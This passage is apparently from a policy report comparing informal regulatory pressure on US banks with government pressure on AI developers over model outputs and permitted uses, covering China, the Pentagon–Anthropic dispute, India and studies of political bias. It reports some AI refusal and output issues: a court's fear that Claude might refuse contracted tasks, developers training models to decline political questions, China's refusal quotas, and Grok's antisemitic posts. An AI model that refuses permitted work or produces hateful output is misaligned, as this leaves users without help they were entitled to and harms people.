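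Analysts suggested that Beijing might be protecting Chinese chipmakers or seeking leverage before Trump's planned visit in April. Neither aim has much to do with the cybersecurity laws the CAC cited when it summoned Nvidia about the H20. If officials were already pursuing those aims in 2025, "backdoor" risk gave them a justification, much as reputation risk did for FDIC officials who disliked payday lending. But a government that depends on a rival's chips also has reason to worry that they could be controlled remotely, and the public evidence doesn't establish whether security or these other aims motivated the summons.

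### AI developers

Reports of meetings with AI developers also depend on unnamed sources. In July 2026, three people told Reuters that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. According to Business Standard's *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models*, officials were still asking about possible rules and had not issued instructions. Even without instructions, a company could delay releasing its next model abroad if such rules might cover it.

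In September the CAC reportedly summoned seven Chinese AI developers because Anthropic, an American competitor, had accused them in a document of secretly passing their customers' requests to its Claude models and collecting the answers. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* says the CAC was investigating whether two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had sent sensitive user data abroad in this way, which would be a proper subject for a data regulator.

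The CAC's choice of DeepSeek and Moonshot is harder to assess. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) points out that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million of roughly 190 million exchanges to Alibaba. A journalist who broke the story said the CAC had focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. That is plausible, since the sensitivity of the data matters more here than the number of exchanges. But the CAC had announced neither the summonses nor its grounds for them, so outsiders could not tell whether Alibaba had explained itself better or was better connected.

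### What speed costs

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *Agility Over Stability* (2022) and *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulators can move very quickly once the top leadership wants action, because courts and legislators do little to restrain them. The same concentration of power makes policy volatile. Agencies left the platforms alone for years, competed to look strict after leaders signaled displeasure, and eased off when the economy suffered.

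Published rules often follow the private pressure. In February 2021 the banking regulator issued a binding version of the 30 percent requirement, and the market regulator published antitrust guidelines for platforms. In October 2026 four agencies met more than 30 carmakers over reports of broken brake pedal brackets, and the industry ministry then said it would revise its standards, according to Global Times' *Four Chinese authorities urge over 30 major automakers to strengthen testing*. The FDIC, by comparison, twice drafted a policy on tax refund loans and never issued it. Other companies can learn from a later rule what officials expect, but the rule doesn't help a company that has already complied.

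The case of the ride-hailing company Didi shows the risk of treating a regulator's suggestion as optional. The Wall Street Journal, again citing unnamed people, reported that the CAC had suggested Didi postpone its New York listing and check its data security, but had not ordered it to. Didi listed on June 30, 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a review, and it soon had Didi's app removed from Chinese app stores. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022 with its shares more than 80 percent below the offer price, and the CAC then fined it 8 billion yuan.

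Share prices are a rough measure of how investors viewed the uncertainty. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose more than 6 percent on the first trading day after its record antitrust fine, and its New York shares rose about 8 percent on the day Ant was fined. Investors seem to have feared an open-ended correction more than a large fine, although they may also have expected bigger fines. Ant's July 2023 offer to buy back shares valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly three quarters less than in 2020. That fall reflects stricter lending rules, the pandemic and a weak economy as well as secrecy.

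Published drafts can cause such shocks too. In December 2023 Tencent's shares fell 12 percent in a day after regulators published draft limits on spending in video games and invited comments. But companies could read the draft and object to it, and regulators removed it from their website within weeks.

The dependence on political favor is harder to measure, but companies behave as if it matters. After Xi called in August 2021 for wealth to be shared more widely, Tencent and Alibaba together promised 150 billion yuan for social causes within about two weeks, although no published law required it. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting with entrepreneurs, and investors studied the seating plan for signs of how regulators would treat Alibaba. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also attended, and nineteen months later the CAC was questioning his staff, according to The Information's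 sources.

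## Do records, delayed publication and inspectors general restrain informal pressure?

China's internet regulator records its summonses but also decides who may read the records. A record restrains an official only if someone who might object reads it and can act on it. US law gives such people several ways to obtain records and act on them, and the disputes over payday lending, tax refund loans and crypto have tested most of these.

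### Written records

The FDIC kept no central record of its letters to banks about payday lenders, so in 2015 its Office of Inspector General used four years of monthly reports that the six regional offices had sent to Washington. The reports recorded concerns about processing payments for payday lenders at three banks, all in the Chicago region. They therefore did not include an Atlanta supervisor's threat in March 2014 to subject a bank to in-depth reviews.

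The Chicago reports had a different weakness, which was that officials in Washington received them but did not use them. From February to August 2013, the regional office told two division heads in Washington that it expected a bank to stop processing a payday lender's payments. That expectation conflicted with the FDIC's written guidance, but nobody told the regional director so until the press had reported on Operation Choke Point. One of the division heads told the auditors he had understood that the region was acting for safety reasons.

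In January 2015, while Congress was asking questions, the FDIC adopted the policy on account closures that it later restated in its settlement with payday lenders. Before raising a closure with a bank, an examiner had to recommend it in writing, give a reason beyond the bank's reputation and get the regional director's approval. Regional directors had to report every such case to the FDIC's board each quarter, and the first two reports listed none.

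That result could mean that examiners had stopped asking banks to close accounts, or that they made their views known without formally recommending anything. The policy forbade "informal suggestions", but the FDIC would probably learn of one only if the bank complained. The auditors also pointed out that the policy did not explicitly cover loans and other credit products. An examiner could object to a bank's loan to a gun dealer without having to report the objection.

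The 2015 policy apparently did not cover the crypto pause letters either, because in them supervisors asked banks to hold back their own crypto activities and did not recommend closing anyone's account.

In 2016 the FDIC extended the writing requirement to supervisory recommendations in general. It later held focus groups to check whether examiners understood the limits on their authority. Wainstein and his colleagues judged in 2020 that these measures were reasonably designed to prevent a recurrence, but they reviewed only the FDIC's instructions to examiners and did not test whether examiners followed them.

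FDIC policy had already required supervisors to document an examiner's disagreement with a rating. But the FDIC Office of Inspector General found that when officials in Washington pushed through two downgrades over tax refund loans, supervisors left out the disagreement in one case and recorded only part of it in the other. Compliance Alliance describes a later review by an inspector general that found nine incorrect reports to the board on enforcement actions. Those reports concerned the ending of consent orders, not account closures, but directors who rely on staff reports could be misled about either.

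Records have still made investigations much easier. In 2023 the inspector general's office could count the pause letters exactly, because the FDIC had written them and set up a procedure for tracking banks' crypto plans. The FDIC (2025) later published 64 records of its correspondence with the banks that received the letters. Officials sent the letters even though doing so left a record, but that record allowed other people to find out about them.

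### Why the public cannot simply ask for the file

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records. Its eighth exemption allows bank regulators to withhold anything "contained in or related to" reports on a bank's examination, operations or condition. Congress wanted to prevent bank runs and keep bankers candid with examiners, but the words "related to" cover far more than ratings and loan files.

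At the request of FDIC managers, the public version of FDIC OIG's *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023) blacks out the number of banks that received pause letters and the number that had received an answer by August 2023, citing the eighth exemption of the Freedom of Information Act. Publishing these totals without naming any bank was very unlikely to start a run, and it would have shown what share of the banks were still waiting, which was the critics' main complaint. An FDIC release of February 2025 says that 24 banks received pause letters.

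Since 2016 the law has also barred an agency from withholding a record unless it foresees some harm from disclosing it. But the agency makes that judgment first, and a requester who disagrees has to sue, as Coinbase did.

### Publishing after a delay

The Federal Reserve already publishes some sensitive information late. Banks that need cash can borrow from it against collateral at the discount window. If depositors learned immediately that their bank had borrowed, some might withdraw their money. Under a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve therefore names the borrowers about two years later, when the loan is little evidence of whether the bank can pay its depositors. Outsiders can still use the names and amounts to ask whether officials lent to the right banks on the right terms. Even with the delay, a bank may avoid borrowing because its name will come out eventually.

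The Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. It agreed to publish them in 1993, after committee members learned that the staff had kept transcripts of earlier meetings. This let economists compare how members spoke before and after they knew that the public would read their words.

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), found that FOMC members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman, Alan Greenspan. For *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software that sorts speech by subject to compare new members, who had reputations to make, with veterans. Publication made the new members prepare more thoroughly but also conform more, and the paper's measure of influence suggested that the better preparation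 mattered more. Publication therefore seems to make officials more guarded, but it doesn't necessarily make their decisions worse.

Interest-rate setters need to argue with each other, so transcripts do serious harm if they make them less frank. Much less is lost if an examiner becomes more guarded about whether a bank should serve a gun shop. But an examiner can also evade a transcript more easily than a committee that has to meet and vote, because he can give his opinion in the corridor instead.

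The length of the delay determines whom publication exposes. After two years, the president who appointed the agency's head is often still in office, and a customer who lost his account may still be in business. Five years is longer than a presidential term, so publication would mostly embarrass people who have left.

A fixed publication date matters at least as much. The FDIC first released the pause letters, with parts blacked out, in December 2024, after a lawsuit backed by Coinbase. It published its wider correspondence with the banks two weeks after a change of administration, when its new leaders had a motive to expose their predecessors. Nothing obliges those leaders to publish their own letters on the same schedule, but an automatic deadline would bind them as well as their predecessors.

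### What the agencies changed in 2026

In August 2026 the OCC proposed that information lose its heightened confidentiality after 25 years, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). If the FDIC had the same rule, its February 2010 letters demanding that two banks give up tax refund loans could keep that protection until 2035, when few of the officials involved would still be working.

The rest of the proposal, and a similar one the FDIC made in June, would mainly make business easier for banks. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that banks could share supervisory information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking permission each time. The public, including customers whose accounts a bank had closed, would still not see this information.

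Two parts of the OCC's proposal could do more to restrain examiners. According to Mondaq's *OCC Follows FDIC In Proposing More Practical Rules*, banks could share confidential information with certain nonprofits and trade associations, and the OCC would delete wording about possible criminal penalties for unauthorized disclosure. If ten banks told their trade association that examiners had criticized the same kind of customer, the association might raise the pattern with the OCC without identifying any of the banks. But deleting the wording would not change the criminal law, so a cautious bank might still say nothing.

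Senator Bill Hagerty had also urged the agencies to let banks share such information confidentially with members of Congress, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* (2026). Mondaq lists six kinds of recipient in the OCC's proposal, and Congress is not among them.

None of these measures would require examiners to log what they say to banks. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the standards the agencies adopted in August narrow what examiners may criticize and limit how far back they look. The standards also stop examiners from tracking how a bank responds to their mildest comments, which protects the bank but leaves fewer records for a later investigator.

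A July 2026 joint statement involves a similar trade-off. After hackers broke into the OCC's email, the three banking agencies agreed that examiners may sometimes inspect highly sensitive material on a bank's own systems without taking a copy, according to Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* (2026). The examples are technical, such as network diagrams, and examiners may still keep what they need for the record.

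### Inspectors general

Inspectors general have produced the best evidence on informal pressure by bank supervisors, partly because they can read an agency's emails without waiting for a bank to complain. Their main weakness is that they usually report late. The report on tax refund loans came out almost four years after the last bank stopped making them. The review of the pause letters came out 19 months after the FDIC sent the first one, early enough that some banks could still have benefited.

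That review found that the FDIC had not set an expected time for answering the banks or defined what would end a pause. But the FDIC OIG was examining whether the FDIC was managing the risks of crypto, not whether it was treating banks fairly. The OIG described the danger mildly, as a risk that people would view the FDIC as unsupportive of banks in the crypto business.

An inspector general can only recommend changes. The FDIC accepted both recommendations in the crypto report and promised to act by January 30, 2024. It resisted the findings on refund loans. Two senior officials replied that the agency had followed its policy and that the supervisory record supported its actions. The FDIC Office of Inspector General answered that their reply had not changed its overall view of the facts, but the office could not discipline anyone or compensate the banks.

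The law also gives inspectors general limited protection from removal by the president. He appoints the inspectors general of the FDIC and the Treasury, the OCC's parent department, with the Senate's consent. He can remove them, but he must first give Congress 30 days' notice and, under a 2022 amendment, detailed reasons. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email without that notice, citing "changing priorities". They included the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which seven months later told lenders to make amends for debanking.

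Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them because he could give the required notice and remove them again 30 days later. The statute therefore guarantees little more than a month's delay and an explanation. An inspector general who wants to keep the job risks less by investigating the previous administration than by investigating the current one.

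Some inspectors general take the risk anyway. Fred Gibson was only the acting inspector general in February 2016, when he sent the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, the refund loan report, which criticized a campaign Gruenberg had supported as vice chairman. Gruenberg had asked for a review of staff conduct in Operation Choke Point, which led to the inquiry, so Gibson did not start out acting against his agency's wishes, but he did not soften the result.

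At the Federal Reserve, by contrast, the chair appoints the inspector general, and removal requires the agreement of two thirds of the Board. This protects the inspector general better from the White House, but he or she still owes the job to the institution under review.

### Ombudsmen, appeals and Congress

A bank can complain in confidence to the FDIC's ombudsman while the pressure is still going on. In the six months after the FDIC advertised this option in January 2015, the ombudsman's office received 18 communications. Two concerned pressure to drop customers such as payment processors, and one of those banks said it had changed its charter to get away from the FDIC. The ombudsman found both complaints unsubstantiated.

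The FDIC Office of Inspector General could not check these conclusions because the ombudsman would not reveal the banks' names. This secrecy may encourage frightened banks to come forward, but it also prevents anyone from verifying the ombudsman's work. Executives at three banks told the auditors about similar pressure over payment processors, which is some reason to doubt that both complaints were baseless. The public could not judge the conclusions either, since the ombudsman's 2019 report was its first in almost a decade, according to the FDIC's *Office of the Ombudsman Report on 2019 & 2020 Activities*.

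Appeals can fail even when a bank has a written decision to contest. Banks that made refund loans complained about officials' behavior in their rating appeals. When the FDIC's enforcement cases voided those appeals, the agency dropped the complaints too. One bank wrote directly to the FDIC's board and its chairman at the time, Sheila Bair. Bair told managers to look into the complaint, but they did not give a full or accurate account of the abusive behavior.

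Congress can read confidential files without publishing them. Gibson sent the complete refund loan report to the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Financial Services Committee on the same day he sent it to Gruenberg, while the public at first received only a summary. But a committee's majority decides what to pursue. Republicans controlled the House when it investigated Operation Choke Point and the refund loans under a Democratic president, and a majority from the president's own party would have had less reason to investigate.

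### Which safeguard helps against which failure

Unrecorded remarks are the hardest problem to correct, because most of these safeguards depend on written records. One remedy would be to require both the examiner and the bank to make a note of any conversation about a lawful customer. An examiner who left something out would risk being contradicted by the bank's note, and a bank would not single itself out by writing one, because every bank would have to. Some Japanese agencies routinely put guidance in writing, which also keeps firms from being singled out. The examiner and the bank could still agree to write nothing, especially if the bank had an application pending.

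| Safeguard | Unrecorded remark | Pretext | Captured reviewer | Bank too afraid to complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of contacts | Works only if someone makes the entry | Preserves the stated reason for comparison with other cases | No help if only the agency reads it | Helps if entries are routine |
| Publication on a fixed date | No help | Lets outsiders compare cases | Lets the public judge without the reviewer | Helps, since the bank need not act |
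| Inspector general | Can question both sides, but must know to ask | Can compare the stated reason with internal emails | Weak, since the president can remove most of them | Can start without a complaint |
| Ombudsman | Can hear the bank's account | Weak without access to the real motive | Weak, since the ombudsman works for the agency | Offers secrecy, but the bank must come forward |
| Supervisory appeal | No help without a written decision | Can test the stated reason | Weak, since the panel belongs to the agency | No help |
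| Congress | Can question officials | Can demand emails | Can bypass the reviewer if the majority wants to | Little help until others complain |

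## How governments have pressed AI developers over model outputs and permitted uses

A bank cannot legally repeat what its examiner said, so investigators needed years to learn how US officials had pressed banks. AI developers are freer to talk, and officials have applied much of the pressure on them in public. The disputes concern how models answer political questions and which uses developers allow.

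### Demands from Congress and Missouri

In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 companies, including Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content, to learn whether officials had "coerced or colluded with" AI companies, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The request covered five years and mentioned efforts to limit "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination", according to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*. The letters, which Engadget calls subpoenas, were requests that Jordan's committee could follow with subpoenas.

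The Biden administration had pressed developers on bias partly in public. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, which included research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. Jordan was looking for private pressure behind such promises, but his letters are evidence only that he suspected it. He also did not send a letter to xAI, the AI company of Elon Musk, who was then working for President Trump.

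That July, the office of Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, accused ChatGPT, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini of giving "deeply misleading answers" when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, though it said that only three of the four had put Trump last. Bailey accused the companies of spreading "fake news", The Jerusalem Post reported. Relying on the state's consumer protection law, the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, he gave Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta until July 23 to hand over records of how they choose data and train their models, according to Particle.news' *Missouri AG Launches Probe Into AI Chatbots' Trump Antisemitism Rankings*.

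Consumer protection law is a poor fit for this complaint because it punishes sellers who deceive customers about facts, and a ranking of presidents is an opinion that the user asked for. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* calls Bailey's claim "logically opposite" to Jordan's, because Bailey was in effect complaining that the companies did not censor their models enough. Missouri was also one of the two states that sued in *Murthy v. Missouri*, where it argued that federal officials should not press platforms over lawful posts. None of the four companies announced a change to its chatbot in response to Bailey. But answering such a demand takes lawyers' time, and a developer can avoid the next one with little effort by training its model to decline the question.

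### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that uses the government's power as a buyer. Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when people ask for facts, and they must be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor must pay the cost of removing the model.

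The order does not govern what a company sells to the public, but a condition on federal sales could still affect the answers that everyone gets. Developers usually build their government and consumer products from the same underlying model, and training two versions that answer political questions differently would be expensive.

The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance that December and gave agencies until March 2026 to adopt procedures. The guidance is milder than the order's title suggests. Vendors can show compliance mainly by disclosing documents, such as an acceptable use policy, a description of the model and instructions for users. They must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies are supposed to avoid demanding the most sensitive technical data. The rule is therefore easy to satisfy on paper, but it leaves the harder question of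 whether a particular answer is "ideological" to the officials who manage the contract, and they can settle it with the vendor in private.

Democrats objected to the order as Jordan had objected to Biden's officials. Senator Edward Markey wrote to the heads of the leading AI companies that the administration was using federal contracts to influence the political views in chatbots' answers, and urged them to resist. Democrats have also complained about chatbots' outputs. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Defense Department's contract with xAI, worth up to $200 million, after xAI's chatbot Grok had published antisemitic posts. Like Bailey, Warren was asking the government to hold a chatbot's answers against the company that made it, though a buyer has good reason to ask whether a model that praises Hitler is reliable enough for military work.

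The companies did not challenge the order in court. Within a month of its signing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each agreed to supply federal agencies with their AI for a nominal price, usually a dollar or less.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious confrontation so far was over permitted uses. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the confrontation developed, based mostly on facts that neither side disputed.

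The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were contractual, and the company had no technical means to enforce them. In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data.

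The two sides argued by email for months, mostly privately and politely, while each also stated its position in public. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

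Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

No statute gave him that power. The department's lawyers later told the court that the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about what might happen to them if they stayed. They were reacting much as a bank does when it drops a customer because it expects its examiner to object. But in Anthropic's case, both the customers and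 a judge could read the threat themselves.

Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that the department made two formal designations on March 3 under separate laws. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. Anthropic sued over the designations in different courts on March 9, and the courts have disagreed.

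In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the president and Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had punished it without giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, written after the social media posts, which said that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could secretly control Claude after the military installed it. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here" on a contract.

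Lin accepted that the department can choose another supplier. Her objection was to everything it did beyond that.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case under section 4713. On April 8 three judges refused to suspend that designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 they ruled for the government, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. The majority said the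 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk Congress had in mind.

The rulings conflict less over the statutes than they seem to, because "any person" is much broader than "an adversary". The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because the D.C. Circuit found no violation in much the same events. For now, the department may remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in defense work, and other agencies may continue to buy it.

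Supporters of the designation have a serious argument about control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, wrote for the America First Policy Institute that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop defense contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

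On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

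### India's advisory and China's tests

In February 2024 an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had called his policies fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, wrote on social media that the answer broke India's internet rules and several provisions of criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics.

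On March 1 the ministry issued an advisory telling large platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indians any AI model that was still under test or unreliable, a description that fits every chatbot. It gave them 15 days to report on what they had done. The ministry cited the Information Technology Act and its 2021 rules, under which a platform can lose its protection from liability for what users post, but neither created a permit system for AI models. After investors and founders protested, Chandrasekhar said the advisory did not apply to start-ups. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models instead.

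Publicity probably explains why the licensing system lasted only two weeks. During those weeks, Google announced that Gemini would decline many questions about elections in India. Google had already said the previous December that it would restrict such answers ahead of the 2024 elections, including in the United States. The advisory may have affected the timing or breadth of the restriction, but no public evidence shows that it was the reason for it.

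China licenses AI models and tests their political output before the public can use them. Under rules in force since August 2023, generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details with the CAC, the internet regulator. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

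A Chinese technical standard published in February 2024 set numerical limits for model refusals. A developer has to write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and show that it refuses at least 95 percent of them. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these. The second test prevents a developer from passing with a model that will not discuss politics at all. A national standard with similar tests took effect in November 2025.

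These thresholds are public, but officials also test each model with their own unpublished questions. An employee of one Chinese developer told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its competitors what they had done, guessed at what to change and passed months later. A developer that doesn't know why its model failed has good reason to make it more cautious than the rules require.

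### Which pressure was public

| Case | Channel | Power cited | Public or private | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's letters | Investigation | Congressional oversight | Public letters about private contacts | No AI developer has published its answer |
| Bailey's demands | Investigation, publicity | State consumer protection law | Public | No announced change |
| "Woke AI" order | Procurement | Federal control over purchases | Public rules; private contract management | Companies kept selling |
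| Pentagon and Anthropic | Procurement, publicity | Two supply chain laws; threat to use the Defense Production Act | Private talks and ultimatum, then public posts | Refused and sued |
| India's advisory | Licensing, publicity | Information technology law | Public | Google said it had addressed the answer |
| China's filing | Licensing | Generative AI rules of 2023 | Public thresholds; private tests | Developers adjust models and apply again |

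Publicity helped the targets contest the pressure, though it did not make the officials milder. Lin relied heavily on the posts by Trump and Hegseth to find retaliation, and the Supreme Court's test for coercion in *NRA v. Vullo* is much easier to apply to a written threat than to one recalled from memory. India's start-ups could protest against the advisory because they had read it. The February 24 ultimatum was private, but Anthropic was free to describe it in court.

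The table also overrepresents public pressure, because outsiders can only list cases they have heard of. If an official phoned a developer about a model's answer and the developer quietly changed the model, neither side would have much reason to mention it.

### Have models' political answers changed?

Such a change might still show up in the models' answers. Several research groups have measured these answers and found differences between models and changes over time, but nobody has linked a change in an American model to an official's demand.

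One way to look for an effect of the July 2025 order is to compare models released before and after it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how consistently a model treats requests from opposite political sides, in both tone and helpfulness. If the order had made models more neutral, these scores should have risen. The first column below gives the score of a model each company released by mid-August 2025, too early for the order to have had much influence on its training. The second gives the score of each company's newest model in the study.

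| Company | Released by August 2025 | Newest tested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 64.7% | GPT-5.5: 57.2% | −7.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 44.4% | Claude Opus 4.7: 51.8% | +7.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 62.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 56.6% | −6.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 50.5% | Grok 4.3: 48.4% | −2.1 |

Only Anthropic's score rose. In between, OpenAI's score fell to 43.0 percent with GPT-5.2, and xAI's reached 67.5 percent with Grok 4.1 Fast. Swings of that size between neighboring releases suggest that ordinary changes in training affect the score more than any steady political pressure does. The measure shows that a model treats the two sides differently, but not which side it favors.

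*PoliticsBench* (2026) does measure the direction of models' political lean, using role-played scenarios and a scale from −100 for the most conservative values to +100 for the most liberal. Eight months after the order, seven of the eight models still leaned left by this measure, scoring between 19 and 39. Grok's average of about −8 was too close to zero, given how much its answers varied, to call it conservative with confidence. The test used only 20 scenarios, and there are no earlier scores on the same scenarios to show whether the models leaned further left before the order.

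The companies have become more interested in appearing neutral. OpenAI published its own tests of political bias in October 2025 and Anthropic did so in November, after the order but before the budget office's guidance. That timing is consistent with preparing for federal buyers. But Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, and a company with customers in both parties has a commercial reason to appear neutral anyway.

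The best-documented deliberate change came from a model's owner. In early July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks, and xAI removed the line. Musk had complained for months that Grok repeated left-wing views, and Trump had not yet signed his order. Researchers who compared only Grok's June and August answers could easily have attributed the change to Washington.

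The evidence of official influence is stronger for China. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 24 issues and found that DeepSeek's model consistently supported the Chinese government where most of the others took the opposite side. Chinese law requires roughly this result, and regulators test for it, but the law may not fully explain it. Changing the language of the question shifted models' positions more than any other method the researchers tried, which suggests that those positions come partly from the training text. Chinese text has been censored for decades, so a model trained on a lot of it might favor the government even before anyone filtered its answers.

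Better evidence on American models would require asking the same models the same questions at short intervals, before and after an official's demand. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) shows that this is feasible. The study put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models over more than 100 days, but it took place during the 2024 election season, before the demands described here. A similar study could date a change to within days. To explain the change, researchers would also need the developer's training instructions and its correspondence with officials from the same weeks, and developers rarely publish either in full.

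## Could confidential oversight of AI developers become a tool of political control?

In 2026 the US government began reviewing the most capable AI models before their release, so developers and officials now have much more to write to each other about. The White House has kept the rules of this review secret. AI developers also answer confidentially to the European Commission, several US states and outside testers, but few of these could trade a favor as easily as the officials behind the White House review.

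### The White House review of new models

President Trump ordered the review on June 2, 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order describes this framework as voluntary, disclaims any licensing requirement and creates no rights enforceable in court. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have exclusive access to a model.

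Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable, but the public lost access too. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). A Harvard Law Review essay expresses doubt that export law fits the case. In May 2025, the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the control list.

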